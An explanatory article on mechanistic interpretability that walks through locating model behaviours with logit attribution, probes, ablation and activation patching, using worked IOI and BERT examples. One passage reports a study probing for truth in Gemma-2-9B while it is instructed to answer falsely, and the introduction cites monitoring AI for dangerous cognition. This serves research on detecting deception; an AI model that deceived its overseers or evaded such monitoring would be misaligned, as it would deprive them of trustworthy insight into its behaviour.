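# Finding the internal components that produce a model's behaviour, and checking the finding

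## What it means to locate a behaviour inside a model

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research concerned with explaining what a neural network does by describing the computations inside it. Developers don't write those computations by hand. They design a training process that sets the network's numerical parameters, and even they mostly do not understand how the resulting system works. In localisation, one of the field's main projects, a researcher picks a behaviour, such as completing a certain kind of sentence correctly, and tries to identify the parts of the network that produce it.

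Researchers try to locate behaviours inside models for both scientific and practical reasons. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists goals for the field that include monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous cognition, modifying their internal mechanisms, and predicting how they will act in unseen situations. An auditor wants to know which part of a model to watch, and an engineer repairing a fault wants to know which part to change. Both depend on the localisation being right, and it can be wrong in ways that are easy to miss.

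### The parts of a transformer

Most of the evidence concerns transformers, the architecture behind today's large language models. Software splits a text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model predicts the next token. To do this, the model converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers called an embedding. Each layer of the model then updates the vector at every token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. Each layer takes its input from the residual stream and adds its output back in, so the vector at any depth is the sum of the embedding and everything that earlier layers have added.

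A layer contains attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention heads move information between positions. A head computes weights that determine how much it draws from the current position and each earlier one. It uses these weights to average transformed copies of the vectors at those positions, then adds a transformed version of the average to the current position. In symbols, the head's output at position *i* is W_O Σ_j A_ij W_V x_j, where x_j is the residual stream at position *j*, A_ij is the weight that position *i* gives to position *j*, and W_V and W_O are learned matrices that determine what the head copies and in what form it arrives.

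The MLP processes each position separately. Each of its neurons computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream at that position, passes the sum through a non-linear function, and adds a fixed vector, scaled by the result, back to the same position. After the last layer, the model converts the final position's vector into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, so that a token whose logit exceeds another's by *d* is *e*^*d* times as probable.

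Each layer reads from a shared sum and adds its output to it, so researchers can draw the model as a graph. The nodes are heads, MLP layers or smaller units, and an edge runs from one node to any later node whose input includes its output. A head in layer 2 can have an edge to a head in layer 9, because the earlier head's output is still a term in the sum. A circuit is a subgraph that a researcher claims carries out some behaviour.

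Researchers choose which units to study. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model used in much of this work, has 12 layers of 12 heads. A researcher could work with the 144 heads, treat each head at each token position as a separate node, or study single neurons. Sharkey and colleagues warn that neurons and heads often respond to several unrelated things, so the divisions in the architecture may not match the divisions in the computation. "Component" here means any part of the network that a researcher can change on its own, including a direction in a vector. A component's activation is the value or vector it computes on a particular input.

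### Turning a behaviour into a measurement

A researcher has to choose a set of prompts, a contrast, and a metric to test a claim as vague as "the model keeps track of who is receiving the gift".

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced the standard example, indirect object identification (IOI). *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for comparing localisation methods, gives the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which the model should continue with "Mary". A simple rule for solving the task is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice and output the other. Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, so a result does not depend on one pair of names or one phrasing.

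The model must also be able to do the task. Mueller and colleagues found that GPT-2 small had 92% accuracy on IOI and 0% on two-digit addition. GPT-2 small therefore has no addition behaviour to locate, even if some of its components respond to numerals.

The contrast is a second prompt that differs from the first only in a detail that should change the answer, in this case who the giver is. The logits below are invented for illustration.

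| Prompt | Logit of "Mary" | Logit of "John" | Mary minus John |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean: "… John gave an apple to" | 16 | 12 | +4 |
| Counterfactual: "… Mary gave an apple to" | 12.5 | 15.5 | −3 |

The last column is the logit difference, the score for the right answer to the clean prompt minus the score for a chosen wrong one. On the clean prompt "Mary" is *e*⁴, or about 55, times as probable as "John"; on the counterfactual prompt "John" is about 20 times as probable as "Mary". The behaviour has become a swing of 7 between two nearly identical inputs, and a localisation is a claim about which components carry that swing from the changed word to the output. (Papers differ on the sign. Mueller and colleagues subtract the clean answer's logit from the counterfactual answer's.)

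Changing the contrasting prompt can change which components stand out. Wang and colleagues replaced the names in their prompts with three unrelated ones, so that no name occurs twice and the sentence has no single plausible recipient. A component that only detects that some name has been repeated will stand out in this comparison, but it may not in the comparison with the swapped giver, where both prompts repeat a name. Mueller and colleagues accordingly say that the counterfactual input defines the task to a large extent.

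The choice of metric also affects which behaviour is being studied. Suppose that a head adds 2 to the logit of "Mary", the right name, and 2 to the logit of "John", the wrong one. The probability of "Mary" rises, because both names gain on every other word in the vocabulary, but the logit difference between them stays the same. A researcher measuring probability would therefore count the head as a candidate, while one measuring the logit difference would not. The first is studying how the model produces a name, and the second how it chooses the right one. Wang and colleagues' results for GPT-2 small also show a gap between the two measures. Across 100,000 prompts, the model had an average logit difference of 3.56 and ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, yet the right name's average probability was only 49%. A difference of 3.56 makes the right name about 35 times as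 probable as the wrong one, so most of the remaining probability must lie on other words.

### Lesions, mediators and circuits

The reasoning behind localisation is older than neural networks. Nineteenth-century neurologists inferred what a region of the brain does from what patients lost after an injury to it. In a famous case from 1861, Paul Broca linked the loss of speech to damage to the left frontal lobe. In a neural network, researchers can do the damage deliberately. They ablate a component, which means removing its contribution, for example by setting its activation to zero or to an average, and then check whether the behaviour still occurs.

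Causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for splitting a cause's effect into routes, provided a more precise tool. In the textbook example, a drug gives patients headaches, the headaches lead them to take aspirin, and the aspirin affects the disease. The aspirin is a mediator because part of the drug's total effect passes through it. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) studies gender bias in language models, treating their neurons and attention heads as mediators. In its worked example, the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4% after "The nurse said that", a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. With "nurse" changed to "man", the ratio rose to 13.1. The total effect, defined as the proportional change in the ratio, is 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6.

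To find how much of this passes through one neuron, they left the prompt about the nurse unchanged and set only that neuron to the value it takes on the prompt about the man. The resulting change in the ratio is the neuron's indirect effect. To measure the direct effect, they changed the prompt and held the neuron at its original value. A researcher can run the same model on the same sentence as often as needed, whereas a medical trial can never observe the same patient both with and without the drug. Vig and colleagues found that much of the bias effect was concentrated in relatively few components. Overwriting an activation with its value from another input, as they did, is now usually called activation patching.

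The idea of circuits came from a series of articles in the online journal *Distill* that tried to reverse-engineer image classifiers. Elhage and colleagues extended this work to transformers, starting with toy models that had at most two layers and no MLPs. Wang and colleagues then combined circuit analysis with a generalised form of Vig's interventions and described a circuit for IOI in GPT-2 small.

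### Readable, influential, used

A researcher may write that a component "encodes" a behaviour, "controls" it or "is responsible for" it. These verbs don't distinguish between three claims that need different evidence. Information about the behaviour is readable from a component if a researcher can recover it from the component's activation, usually by training a small classifier called a probe. A component has influence if changing its activation changes the output. The model uses a component if, on ordinary inputs and without intervention, the component computes something that later components turn into the behaviour.

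Readability is a weak requirement. *Use and usability* (2026), a survey of what several disciplines mean by representation, says that in the broadest sense, any internal state that depends statistically on something represents it. In that sense, a person's heart rate represents their excitement. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses the philosopher Harding's 2023 criteria, which separately require that the system use the information to perform a given task. The task matters because a model may use a component for one purpose but not for another.

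The claim someone needs depends on their goal. A monitor that raises an alarm can work from readable information, even if the model doesn't use it, as long as the correlation holds in the conditions where the monitor runs. An engineer who wants to remove a behaviour needs to find components that the model uses, because deleting information that is only readable may have no effect. Even a component the model uses may not be the best place to edit.

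Grammatical number in BERT, an older language model that fills in masked words, is a clear example of information that can be read from a layer where the model doesn't use it. Given "The boy that holds the keys [blank] to the movies", BERT should rate "goes" above "go", and to do so it needs the number of "boy". In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) trained linear probes on the vectors at the noun's position and could recover its number almost perfectly at all 12 layers. They then erased the number by removing the direction the probe relied on, training a new probe on what was left, and repeating this until no linear probe could recover it. Erasing number at the noun damaged the choice of verb only up to layer 8, so the model no longer needed it there for this task in later layers, although probes could still read it just as well. At the position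 of the missing verb, erasure did harm only after layer 9. Lasri and colleagues conclude that the information had moved from noun to verb in the earlier layers, mostly through other words in the sentence.

The architecture makes such leftovers likely. Elhage and colleagues point out that information added to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer deletes it, so a probe can find it long after the last component that used it has run. A probe may also find information that the model never used. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences so that tense could not help. Probes still distinguished past from present in new sentences with 78 to 83% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Much of this came from the pretrained word vectors the models started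 with. Without them, accuracy fell to between 61 and 63%, still above chance. These models were small and predate the dominance of transformers, but *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020), whose erasure method Lasri and colleagues adopted, tested BERT and found no correlation between how well a probe recovers a property and how much the model's predictions depend on it.

A poor probe result does not rule out a component either. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a vision transformer that counts shapes in an image. They paired a one-shape image with a two-shape image that had the same shape in the same position, then patched the activation at that position from the two-shape image into the one-shape image. In the middle layers this changed the model's count from 1 to 2, although probes recovered the count poorly there. In the final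 layers probes on the same positions exceeded 90% accuracy, but patching had no effect. The study covers only one model and 20 pairs of images. With three or four shapes, the patches often moved the count only part of the way.

A component can also influence the model's answer without being used to choose it. A head in GPT-2 small might add the same vector to the residual stream whichever names the prompt contains. If later layers had adjusted to that vector in training, setting the head's output to zero would disrupt their computations and could reduce the logit difference from 4 to 1. Yet the head would have no part in choosing between Mary and John, and swapping its activation between the clean and counterfactual prompts would change nothing, because the two activations are the same. Wang and colleagues raise this concern about zero ablation, noting that zero is an arbitrary value and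 that later components may rely on a component's average output as a constant. They also found that GPT-2 small could still do the IOI task after they knocked out any single MLP layer except the first. That result alone doesn't show whether the first MLP layer does anything specific to choosing a recipient or does processing that every task needs.

The distinctions also apply to larger models and to behaviour that matters to an auditor. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a probe for truth in Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while the model was instructed to answer true-or-false questions wrongly. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of learned directions called features. They ranked the features by alignment with the probe and, separately, by how strongly small changes in each feature affected the logit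 difference between "True" and "False". The top 200 features in each ranking had 22 in common. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13 to 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%.

The gap narrowed to 12% against 8.5% when Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, so the probe's own features seem to have a weak effect rather than none. In a test on 800 statements, removing the shared features turned "True" into "False" 86 times and "False" into "True" only 4 times, and the model's answers became no more accurate. Those features help push the model towards answering "True", which is not the same as being the source of its deception.

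## Finding candidates by reading activations

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads. A researcher looking for the ones behind the IOI behaviour could change each in turn and rerun the model. But the computation required grows in proportion to the number of components, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of methods for finding and changing parts of language models. Many researchers therefore start by running the model as usual, recording its activations, and ranking the components by what those activations contain, which takes less computation.

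### Direct logit attribution

The model computes the logit of "Mary" as the dot product of the final residual-stream vector with a fixed vector for that word, taken from a table called the unembedding matrix. Call the two names' vectors u_Mary and u_John. The logit difference is then the dot product of the final vector with d = u_Mary − u_John. Since the final vector is a sum of everything the components have added, a component that adds the vector *o* accounts for *o* · d of the difference. Researchers call this calculation direct logit attribution. (Real models also rescale the final vector before computing logits. Researchers usually hold the scaling factor at its value on that run, so that the shares still add up.)

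Suppose a model has a three-dimensional residual stream, with u_Mary = (2, 0, 1) and u_John = (0, 1, 1), so d = (2, −1, 0). The hypothetical outputs below add up to logits of 16 and 12, as for the clean IOI prompt in the earlier example.

| Component | Vector it adds | Added to "Mary" | Added to "John" | Share of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | (1, −1, 4) | 6 | 3 | +3 |
| Head B | (0, 0, 8) | 8 | 8 | 0 |
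| Head C | (−1, 0, 2) | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Everything else | (1, −1, 0) | 2 | −1 | +3 |
| Sum | (1, −2, 14) | 16 | 12 | +4 |

Head B adds the longest vector, but it raises both names equally and gets a score of zero. Head C favours the wrong name.

The calculation covers only the direct path from a component to the logits, so it misses anything the component does by changing the input to later components. Suppose head A is in a later layer than head B, and A's attention weights depend on the third coordinate, which B supplies. With B removed, A attends to "John" instead of "Mary" and adds (−1, 1, 4), which contributes −3 instead of +3. The logit difference falls from 4 to −2, so removing B reverses the model's answer even though B's score is zero. Wang and colleagues' circuit for IOI contains heads like B, whose output affects which name later heads attend to. Head A's high score is also ambiguous,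 because A may only be copying a name that earlier heads selected.

### The logit lens, attention patterns and comparisons

The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist proposed in 2020, extends the calculation to the whole vocabulary and to any layer. For a vector *z* from the middle of the model, it computes softmax(*z*W_U), where W_U is the unembedding matrix. This is the distribution over next tokens that the model would produce if the remaining layers added nothing. Applying the lens to the residual stream can show the layer at which "Mary" becomes more probable than "John". Applying it to one head's output shows which words the head promotes. Zhang and colleagues cite the "name mover" heads of the IOI circuit as an example of components that researchers have characterised this way.

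A blank reading is harder to interpret, because only the last layer's output has to be in the format that the unembedding matrix decodes. A middle layer may hold the answer in a format that the lens cannot decode. The tuned lens is meant to fix this by training a small correction for each layer, but this adds learned parameters.

Attention patterns are the weights A_ij that a head gives to other positions. If a head at the end of the IOI prompt gives a weight of 0.9 to "Mary", it is an obvious candidate, but the weight alone doesn't determine how much the head adds. The head multiplies the weight by a transformed copy of the vector at "Mary". If that copy has length 0.1, the head adds a vector of length 0.09, whereas a weight of 0.1 on a copy of length 5 would add one of length 0.5. The pattern also doesn't show what the head copied, which could be the name or the word's position in the sentence.

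A researcher can also compare activations on prompts that do and do not elicit the behaviour, and look for the components or layers where they differ most. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a way to find the layers where information about a task diverges. The method needs no training, but its results depend on how well the prompts are matched. If the prompts that elicit the behaviour are also longer, components that respond to length will rank highly. Even in a well-matched IOI pair, every activation that depends on the giver's name will differ, including those that play no part in choosing the recipient.

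### What a probe's accuracy measures

For a property with no obvious output token, such as whether a statement is true, researchers usually train a linear probe on labelled activation vectors *z*. The probe is a classifier of the form softmax(W*z* + b). Training one for every layer or head lets researchers rank the layers or heads by probe accuracy.

A probe can recover information that the model never uses, as Ravichander and colleagues found with tense. This can happen because training a probe searches for any direction that separates the labels, while the weights in the model's later layers are already fixed, and that direction may have no effect on their output. In the example above, the third coordinate of the final vector doesn't affect the choice between the names. A probe could still recover tense from it perfectly if that coordinate were always large in past-tense sentences and small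 in present-tense ones.

A more basic problem is that a probe may learn the task itself rather than read the answer from the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019) addressed this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They probed ELMo, a language model from before transformers became dominant, for parts of speech. As a control, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same set of 45 and kept that tag wherever the word occurred. Because these tags are random, a probe has to memorise which word has which tag. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

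A linear probe reached 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. This probe's high accuracy is therefore weak evidence about ELMo, since it did almost as well on random tags. ELMo's first layer gave the linear probe slightly higher accuracy than the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes can identify individual words more easily from the first layer, which would help with both the real and the random tags.

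If so, accuracy on the control depends on the representation as well as on the probe. The probe in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech tags. By that measure it was the least selective of the probes compared, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a word such as "love", which can be a noun or a verb, has only one tag in the control, so the task rewards pure memorisation and doesn't resemble language.

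Researchers can avoid some of this by designing the control around the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in a state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with early states than with late ones, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. The real probes beat this control by an average AUROC difference of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, with 0.5 for guessing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, treats high selectivity as a sign that a representation really encodes a property, though high selectivity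 doesn't show whether the model uses that property.

### Erasing what the probe found

Elazar and colleagues tested whether BERT uses the properties that probes can read from its activations. Their method, amnesic probing, is the erasure method that Lasri and colleagues later applied to grammatical number. They erased each property from the vectors that feed BERT's word-prediction layer until a probe did no better than guessing the most common label, then measured how well BERT still predicted words. For comparison, they also removed the same number of random directions, because any damage to a vector may make the predictions worse.

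| Property | Probe accuracy (commonest label) | Directions removed | Word prediction before | After erasing the property | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (coarse) | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Grammatical dependency | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

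The probe could detect where phrases start, but erasing that information did not reduce the model's accuracy. Erasing part of speech reduced accuracy by 32 points, compared with about 4 for erasing random directions. The drop from erasing dependency information is much less informative than its size suggests, because it involved removing 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's vectors, and removing 738 at random was almost as destructive.

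In these runs, accuracy started so high because the input included the word BERT had to predict. With the word masked, accuracy started at 57.7%. Erasing information about where phrases end lowered it by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for erasing random directions, so BERT may make slight use of phrase boundaries to predict a masked word. Elazar and colleagues also suggest that layers before the erasure may have already used this information.

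### Readable without an effect, effective without being readable

Two preprints from 2026, each by a single author, compare reading with intervention across several models. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) trained probes to read a target variable on four families of short-answer tasks. Xun used Pythia models of six sizes, between 160 million and 12 billion parameters, with copies saved at eight points in training. At every size, the probes had an AUROC of at least 0.990 from step 1,000 onwards. The 12-billion-parameter model's answers were close to chance at step 1,000, with an AUROC of 0.524, and reached 0.909 only at the end of training.

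Xun then added a vector of length 1 along the probe's direction and measured how much this raised or lowered the correct token's logit relative to the highest other logit. Xun also added random vectors of the same length at the same place. In 43 of the 48 combinations of size and checkpoint, the effect of the probe's direction was within two standard deviations of the random vectors' average effect. Chance would put about two combinations outside that range. In four of the five exceptions, all in the first 2,000 steps, adding the probe's direction pushed the model away from the correct answer. The fifth was a positive effect in the largest model at step 8,000 that had disappeared by step 16,000.

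In these data, a causal effect never reliably appears, although Xun describes representations as becoming readable before they become causal. At the last checkpoint, the effect was still indistinguishable from that of random edits at all six model sizes. A smaller replication on OLMo-2, another open model family, suggested the same at two sizes.

Xun reports no control task, so the nearly perfect probes may have relied on surface features of the prompts, especially at a stage when the models could hardly do the tasks. The relative strength of the intervention also changed during training. In the largest model, the typical size of the activation along the probe's direction grew from 0.038 to 2.16, so an edit of length 1 was about 26 times the typical size at the start and less than half of it at the end. Xun tried other strengths and found that the effect barely changed with strength wherever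 the main result was null. The largest effect anywhere was 0.016, smaller than the typical effect of a random edit in the two biggest models (0.029 and 0.033), so the experiment could have missed a small effect in those models. A null result for the probe's direction also doesn't rule out an effect from another direction in the same layer.

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) reports the opposite mismatch. The experiments covered 12 tasks, such as naming a country's capital, on the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. For each task, Nadaf averaged the activations on prompts with worked examples, subtracted the average on the same prompts without them, and added the resulting "function vector" to the residual stream on new prompts. Nadaf also used the logit lens to check whether the right answer's first token ranked among the top ten at any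 layer without steering.

With a threshold of 10% for both measures, steering worked but the lens failed to find the answer in 10 of the 72 task-model pairs, and the reverse was true in 3. In the base Llama model, the vector for capitals produced the right answer 88% of the time with the best prompt wording (66.5% on average across eight wordings), while the lens found it only 5.6% of the time. In a check that started from a slightly different count of 14 mismatches, a tuned lens resolved only one. A non-linear probe resolved 5 of the 10. The probe's results on object colours are not good evidence that it read the colour from the activations. It ranked the right colour in its top ten 82 to 88% of the time across all six models, but a control probe trained on shuffled labels reached 88 to 99%, because there are so few colours that a probe can score well without using any information about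 the object.

The mismatch is less surprising given that Nadaf compared steered answers with lens readings from unsteered runs. Without steering, the base Llama model named the right capital only 8% of the time, so there was often no right answer for the lens to find. Nadaf also applied the lens after steering, and it found the right capital less than 8% of the time at every layer. But at the last layer the lens gives the model's actual next-token distribution. If the steered answers were mostly right, the capital probably came after the first token, since Nadaf accepted it anywhere in up to five generated tokens. Nadaf also claims that steering matched or beat the lens on every task and model, but in the paper's own results the lens scored 100% and steering 92% on English-to-Spanish translation with the base Mistral model.

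Nadaf's reading of the vectors themselves is more persuasive. When Nadaf projected them onto the vocabulary, even vectors that steered with over 90% accuracy produced mostly unrelated word fragments. On average, 0.3% to 3.5% of the top 50 tokens matched any right answer, depending on the model. Like head B in the example, these vectors can have a large effect through later layers while adding almost nothing directly to the right token.

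Activation readings are therefore useful for choosing what to test. Testing a component that ranks highly for the wrong reason wastes one intervention, but a researcher may never test a component that the ranking misses. When there are only 144 heads, a researcher can test them all and use the readings to interpret the results. In a larger model, it makes sense to combine several rankings, since a head that direct logit attribution misses may stand out when activations are compared. It also makes sense to test some low-ranked components to estimate how many the shortlist has missed.

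## Testing candidates by replacing activations

A shortlisted component is only a candidate until a researcher changes its activation and observes the effect on the behaviour. In activation patching, the replacement activation comes from another run of the same model. For the IOI prompts used earlier, the procedure has four steps.

1. Run the model on the clean prompt, "… John gave an apple to", and store the activation of every candidate. The logit difference is +4.
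2. Run the model on the counterfactual prompt, "… Mary gave an apple to". The logit difference is −3.
3. Run the counterfactual prompt again, but overwrite one candidate's activation with its stored value. All later components then compute their outputs from the altered residual stream.
4. Record the new logit difference, and repeat steps 3 and 4 for the next candidate.

Suppose that patching one head moves the logit difference (LD) from −3 to +0.5. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, define the effect as the change from the counterfactual run, and divide it by the gap between the two unpatched runs:

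raw effect = LD_patched − LD_counterfactual = 0.5 − (−3) = 3.5

recovered fraction = (LD_patched − LD_counterfactual) / (LD_clean − LD_counterfactual) = 3.5 / 7 = 0.5

The fraction is 0 if the patch changes nothing and 1 if it fully restores the clean logit difference. It is negative when the component pushes the model towards the wrong name.

A patch can also recover a fairly high fraction just by damaging the model. If it disrupts the model so badly that both names end up with the same logit, the logit difference is 0 and the recovered fraction is 3/7, or 43%, although the patch carried no information about the recipient. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) warn about this in *How to use and interpret activation patching* and suggest checking the score of each answer separately. A patch that carries the right name should raise the score of "Mary" as well as lower the score of "John".

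Here too, the contrast between the two prompts determines which components patching identifies. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "The Colosseum is in", which a model should continue with "Rome". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" identifies components that process the landmark, while patching in activations from an Italian version of the sentence identifies components that detect the language.

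### Restoring and damaging

The steps above, often called denoising, put a clean activation into a counterfactual run to see whether it restores the behaviour. The reverse, called noising, puts a counterfactual activation into a clean run to see whether it damages the behaviour. The fraction lost is then (LD_clean − LD_patched) / (LD_clean − LD_counterfactual).

Heimersheim and Nanda treat restoration as a test of sufficiency and damage as a test of necessity, and they stress that neither result implies the other. Suppose heads A and B feed a later component C, which raises the logit difference from −3 to +4 when it is fully active. C is active only if both heads carry their clean activations in an AND gate, or if at least one does in an OR gate. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adds a third arrangement, in which C sums its inputs. In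 the table, each head contributes half of the increase in this arrangement.

| How C combines A and B | A restored in the counterfactual run | Both restored | A damaged in the clean run | Both damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | −3 (0% recovered) | +4 | −3 (100% lost) | −3 |
| OR | +4 (100% recovered) | +4 | +4 (0% lost) | −3 |
| Sum | +0.5 (50% recovered) | +4 | +0.5 (50% lost) | −3 |

The results for B alone are the same as for A. In the AND gate, each head is necessary and neither is sufficient, so damaging one head at a time finds both, while restoring one at a time finds neither. In the OR gate, each head is sufficient and neither is necessary, so a researcher who only damaged single heads would rule out both, even though damaging the two together destroys the behaviour.

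Both structures can occur in real transformers. Heimersheim and Nanda give examples in which a later head that depends on an earlier one forms an AND, and redundant heads form an OR, including backup heads that take over when another head fails. Chen and colleagues note that most methods for finding circuits use only damage, so they recover OR gates only in part. They propose running both tests, then classifying connections that only damage reveals as part of AND gates, those that only restoration reveals as part of OR gates, and those that both reveal as additive. The two tests need comparable cut-offs, because if one is stricter, an additive connection may pass only the other and look like part of a gate.

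Whether a component is sufficient also depends on how late in the model it sits. Heimersheim and Nanda describe an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". The counterfactual prompts are random words. Restoring the neuron alone brings back "Prize", but restoring only the head does not, because "Peace" is still missing. Damaging components instead of restoring them identifies the neuron, the head and the embeddings of both words.

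The neuron passes the restoration test because its stored activation comes from a run in which every earlier component had clean input. For the same reason, restoring the whole residual stream at the final position after the last layer would recover 100% of any next-token behaviour, but it would not show which components produce that behaviour. A successful restoration shows that the information passes through a component, but the component may have computed little of it.

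### Testing one connection

When a researcher patches a component, every later component that reads its output receives a different input. Path patching limits the change to one receiver. Since the residual stream is a sum, the researcher can work out what input a receiver R would get if only one sender S had a different output:

x_R − o_S + o′_S

Here x_R is R's original input, o_S is S's original output, and o′_S is the replacement. The researcher runs R on the modified input and passes on R's new output, while all other components still receive o_S from S. If the logit difference changes, the connection from S to R matters.

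In the earlier three-dimensional example, removing head B reversed the answer even though B's direct score was zero. Changing one connection at a time shows why. Removing B's vector only from head A's input lowers the logit difference from 4 to −2, while removing it only from the final sum leaves the difference at 4. B therefore affects the logit difference only through A.

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend path patching to distinguish two cases that look the same when a researcher patches whole components. In the first, one head influences the answer only through another. In the second, that head influences the answer directly, while the other reads its output and strengthens or partly cancels the effect. Patching the direct path from that head to the output changes the answer only in the second case.

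Restoring and damaging connections also give different results. In the "Nobel Peace" circuit, restoring the connections from "Nobel" to the head and from "Peace" to the neuron is enough, because the head then passes its corrected output to the neuron. A researcher who instead damages all the connections the circuit doesn't need must leave those two intact, along with the one from the head to the neuron.

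A model has many more connections than components. GPT-2 small has 144 heads but 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers. Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with large units, such as the residual stream at one layer and position, moving on to smaller ones, and using path patching last.

### How the choice of prompt and metric changed the findings

In 2023 researchers mostly did not agree on how to run these experiments. Some wrote a matched counterfactual prompt. Others corrupted the clean prompt by adding random noise to the embeddings of its key words, a method called causal tracing. Zhang and Nanda compared the two approaches, restoring clean activations in every case.

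They first studied factual recall in GPT-2 XL, using 145 pairs of prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". They patched neighbouring MLP layers in groups of five, at the last token of the landmark's name. When they corrupted the prompt with noise, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16. When they swapped the landmarks instead, the peak was hardly visible. Across different group sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swaps. In some arithmetic tasks with another model, however, swaps gave the sharper result.

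Results from IOI suggest why the methods disagree. On clean prompts, the name mover heads, which copy the answer to the output, gave the right name an average attention weight of 0.58. When Zhang and Nanda swapped the giver's name, these heads showed the same pattern with the two names' roles reversed. With noise, the heads split their attention between the names, at 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the heads that direct the name movers' attention recovered 1.04 of the logit difference after a swap but only 0.49 after noise. Zhang and Nanda tentatively suggest that noise breaks the mechanism as well as removing the information. Noise also made one early head look harmful to the task, although other evidence shows that the head helps by detecting the repeated name.

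The choice of word to change also mattered. When Zhang and Nanda changed the giver's name in the second clause and measured the logit difference, both methods found only one of the three name movers. When they instead changed the two names in the first clause, almost every combination of method and metric found all three.

They also found that measuring effects by probability can hide components that work against the right answer. After the swap, the right name had an average probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower the average by more than that. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean, which meant about −0.027 or lower for negative effects. One head that reliably works against the right name had an effect of −0.022, so they would have missed it. With three unrelated names in the counterfactual prompt, the starting probability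 was 0.0005, and they detected neither of the two heads of this kind using probability. Using the logit difference, which has no lower limit, they detected both after the swap.

Patching several layers together can also exaggerate how concentrated a behaviour is. The peak effect of patching three, five and ten layers together was respectively 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of the effects of patching the same layers one by one. An AND gate would produce this pattern, since restoring its inputs together has a larger effect than restoring each separately. A peak for a group of layers therefore may not come from any single layer in it.

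These experiments covered models of up to 6 billion parameters. Heimersheim and Nanda later reported that noise had fallen out of use, partly because slightly weaker noise can leave the model able to give the right answer. They also prefer the logit difference, but advise computing several metrics because this takes few resources. In their example, a component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

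### Zeros, means and values from other prompts

Ablation is patching with a replacement activation that need not come from a matched prompt. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero, and mean ablation sets it to its average over a dataset. Resample ablation uses the activation from another prompt, either a random one or the matched counterfactual. If it uses the matched counterfactual, it is the same as noising. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) describes optimal ablation as using the value that distorts the model least.

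Two hypothetical neurons show how much the choice of replacement matters. The first, like the constant head imagined earlier, always has an activation of 2.5, and the logit difference falls by 1 for every unit the activation is reduced below that. The second has an activation of +1 when "Mary" is the right answer and −1 when "John" is, and it adds twice its activation to the logit difference. The table gives the logit difference on the clean prompt after each replacement. Before any replacement, it is 4.

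| Replacement | Neuron that is always 2.5 | Neuron that distinguishes the names |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.5 | 2 |
| Mean over both kinds of prompt | 4 | 2 |
| Value from the counterfactual prompt | 4 | 0 |
| Least disruptive fixed value | 4 | 2 |

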